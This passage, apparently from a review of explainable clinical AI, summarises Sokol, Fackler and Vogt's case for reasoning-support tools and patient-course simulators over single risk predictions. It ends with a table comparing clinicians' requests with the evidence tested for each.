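AICare still gives clinicians a prediction and then helps them examine it. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that a prediction is the wrong starting point. In their view, a tool that presents a finished conclusion competes with the doctor's judgement, and an explanation mainly serves to justify that conclusion, leaving the doctor to accept or reject it.

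Sokol and colleagues point out that diagnostic errors come more often from putting information together badly than from a lack of medical knowledge. Doctors may cling to a first impression or settle on a diagnosis before considering all the evidence. Sokol and colleagues want tools that help with those steps. A tool could remind a doctor how common a disease is, point out evidence that does not fit, or bring up a relevant guideline. It could also make the doctor consider another diagnosis before deciding, a technique known as cognitive forcing.

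Their most ambitious suggestion is a simulator of how a patient might progress. If a test result were missing, the tool would show how the patient's course might differ with each possible result and how likely each course was, instead of filling in a likely value and producing one risk score. A doctor could then choose a plan that would work in most of these cases. Two patients with identical measurements today could also get different forecasts if one was recovering and the other getting worse.

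Simulating what happens after a treatment would meet clinicians' requests for trends and uncertainty more fully than a better label on a SHAP bar. But it requires knowing the treatment's effect, which is difficult to learn from past records. The dispute over the AI Clinician was about this difficulty. A persuasive simulation built on a wrong estimate could mislead a doctor at least as badly as a wrong risk score.

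The approach also requires more thinking from doctors, while the primary care clinicians wanted to make fewer judgements during an appointment. Sokol and colleagues suggest presenting a range of choices with their advantages and disadvantages. In the later sepsis experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, physicians made fewer optimal decisions with two or three options than with a single recommendation. Those physicians did not have a simulator, so the result is a reason for caution but does not show that the approach would fail.

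Sokol and colleagues agree with the primary care clinicians that doctors rely on laboratory tests and scanners without understanding the chemistry or physics, because manufacturers, regulators and trained staff take responsibility for making them work. Sokol and colleagues want the same arrangement for AI, preferably with models simple enough to understand directly instead of through an added explanation such as SHAP. Their paper is an argument and reports no tests of these tools.

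### Requests tested on decisions

In 2020, Diprose and colleagues surveyed people about a hypothetical tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, so the answers show only what respondents expected to do.

For some of the requests, the experiments and hospital studies in earlier sections provide at least indirect evidence:

| Request | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
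| Trends | Accuracy with AICare | No significant change, and no separate test of the trend graph |
| A next step | Readmissions after a hospital introduced a tool with suggested actions | Fewer readmissions, but no separate test of the suggestions |
| Links to clinical rules | Quality of antidepressant choices | No detectable advantage over other explanations |
| A clinical explanation in words | Weight of advice in blood orders | Doctors followed the advice more, but the study did not measure correctness |
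| The patient's context and preferences | Opinions of the antidepressant tool | Approval only |
| Validation and trial evidence | Opinions of the antidepressant tool | Approval only |
| Normal ranges, known failures, uncertainty | Requests in interviews and surveys | No test in these studies |
| A display readable in seconds | Preferences and comprehension | Approval of simple charts, but no test of decisions |

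Adding all of these to a display at once would make it hard to learn which ones helped. A study of the salbutamol line, for example, could give every clinician the same sepsis warnings but show the line to only half of the clinicians. Some patients would have asthma without sepsis and others would have both. The line would be useful if it helped clinicians recognise false alarms without making them miss sepsis.
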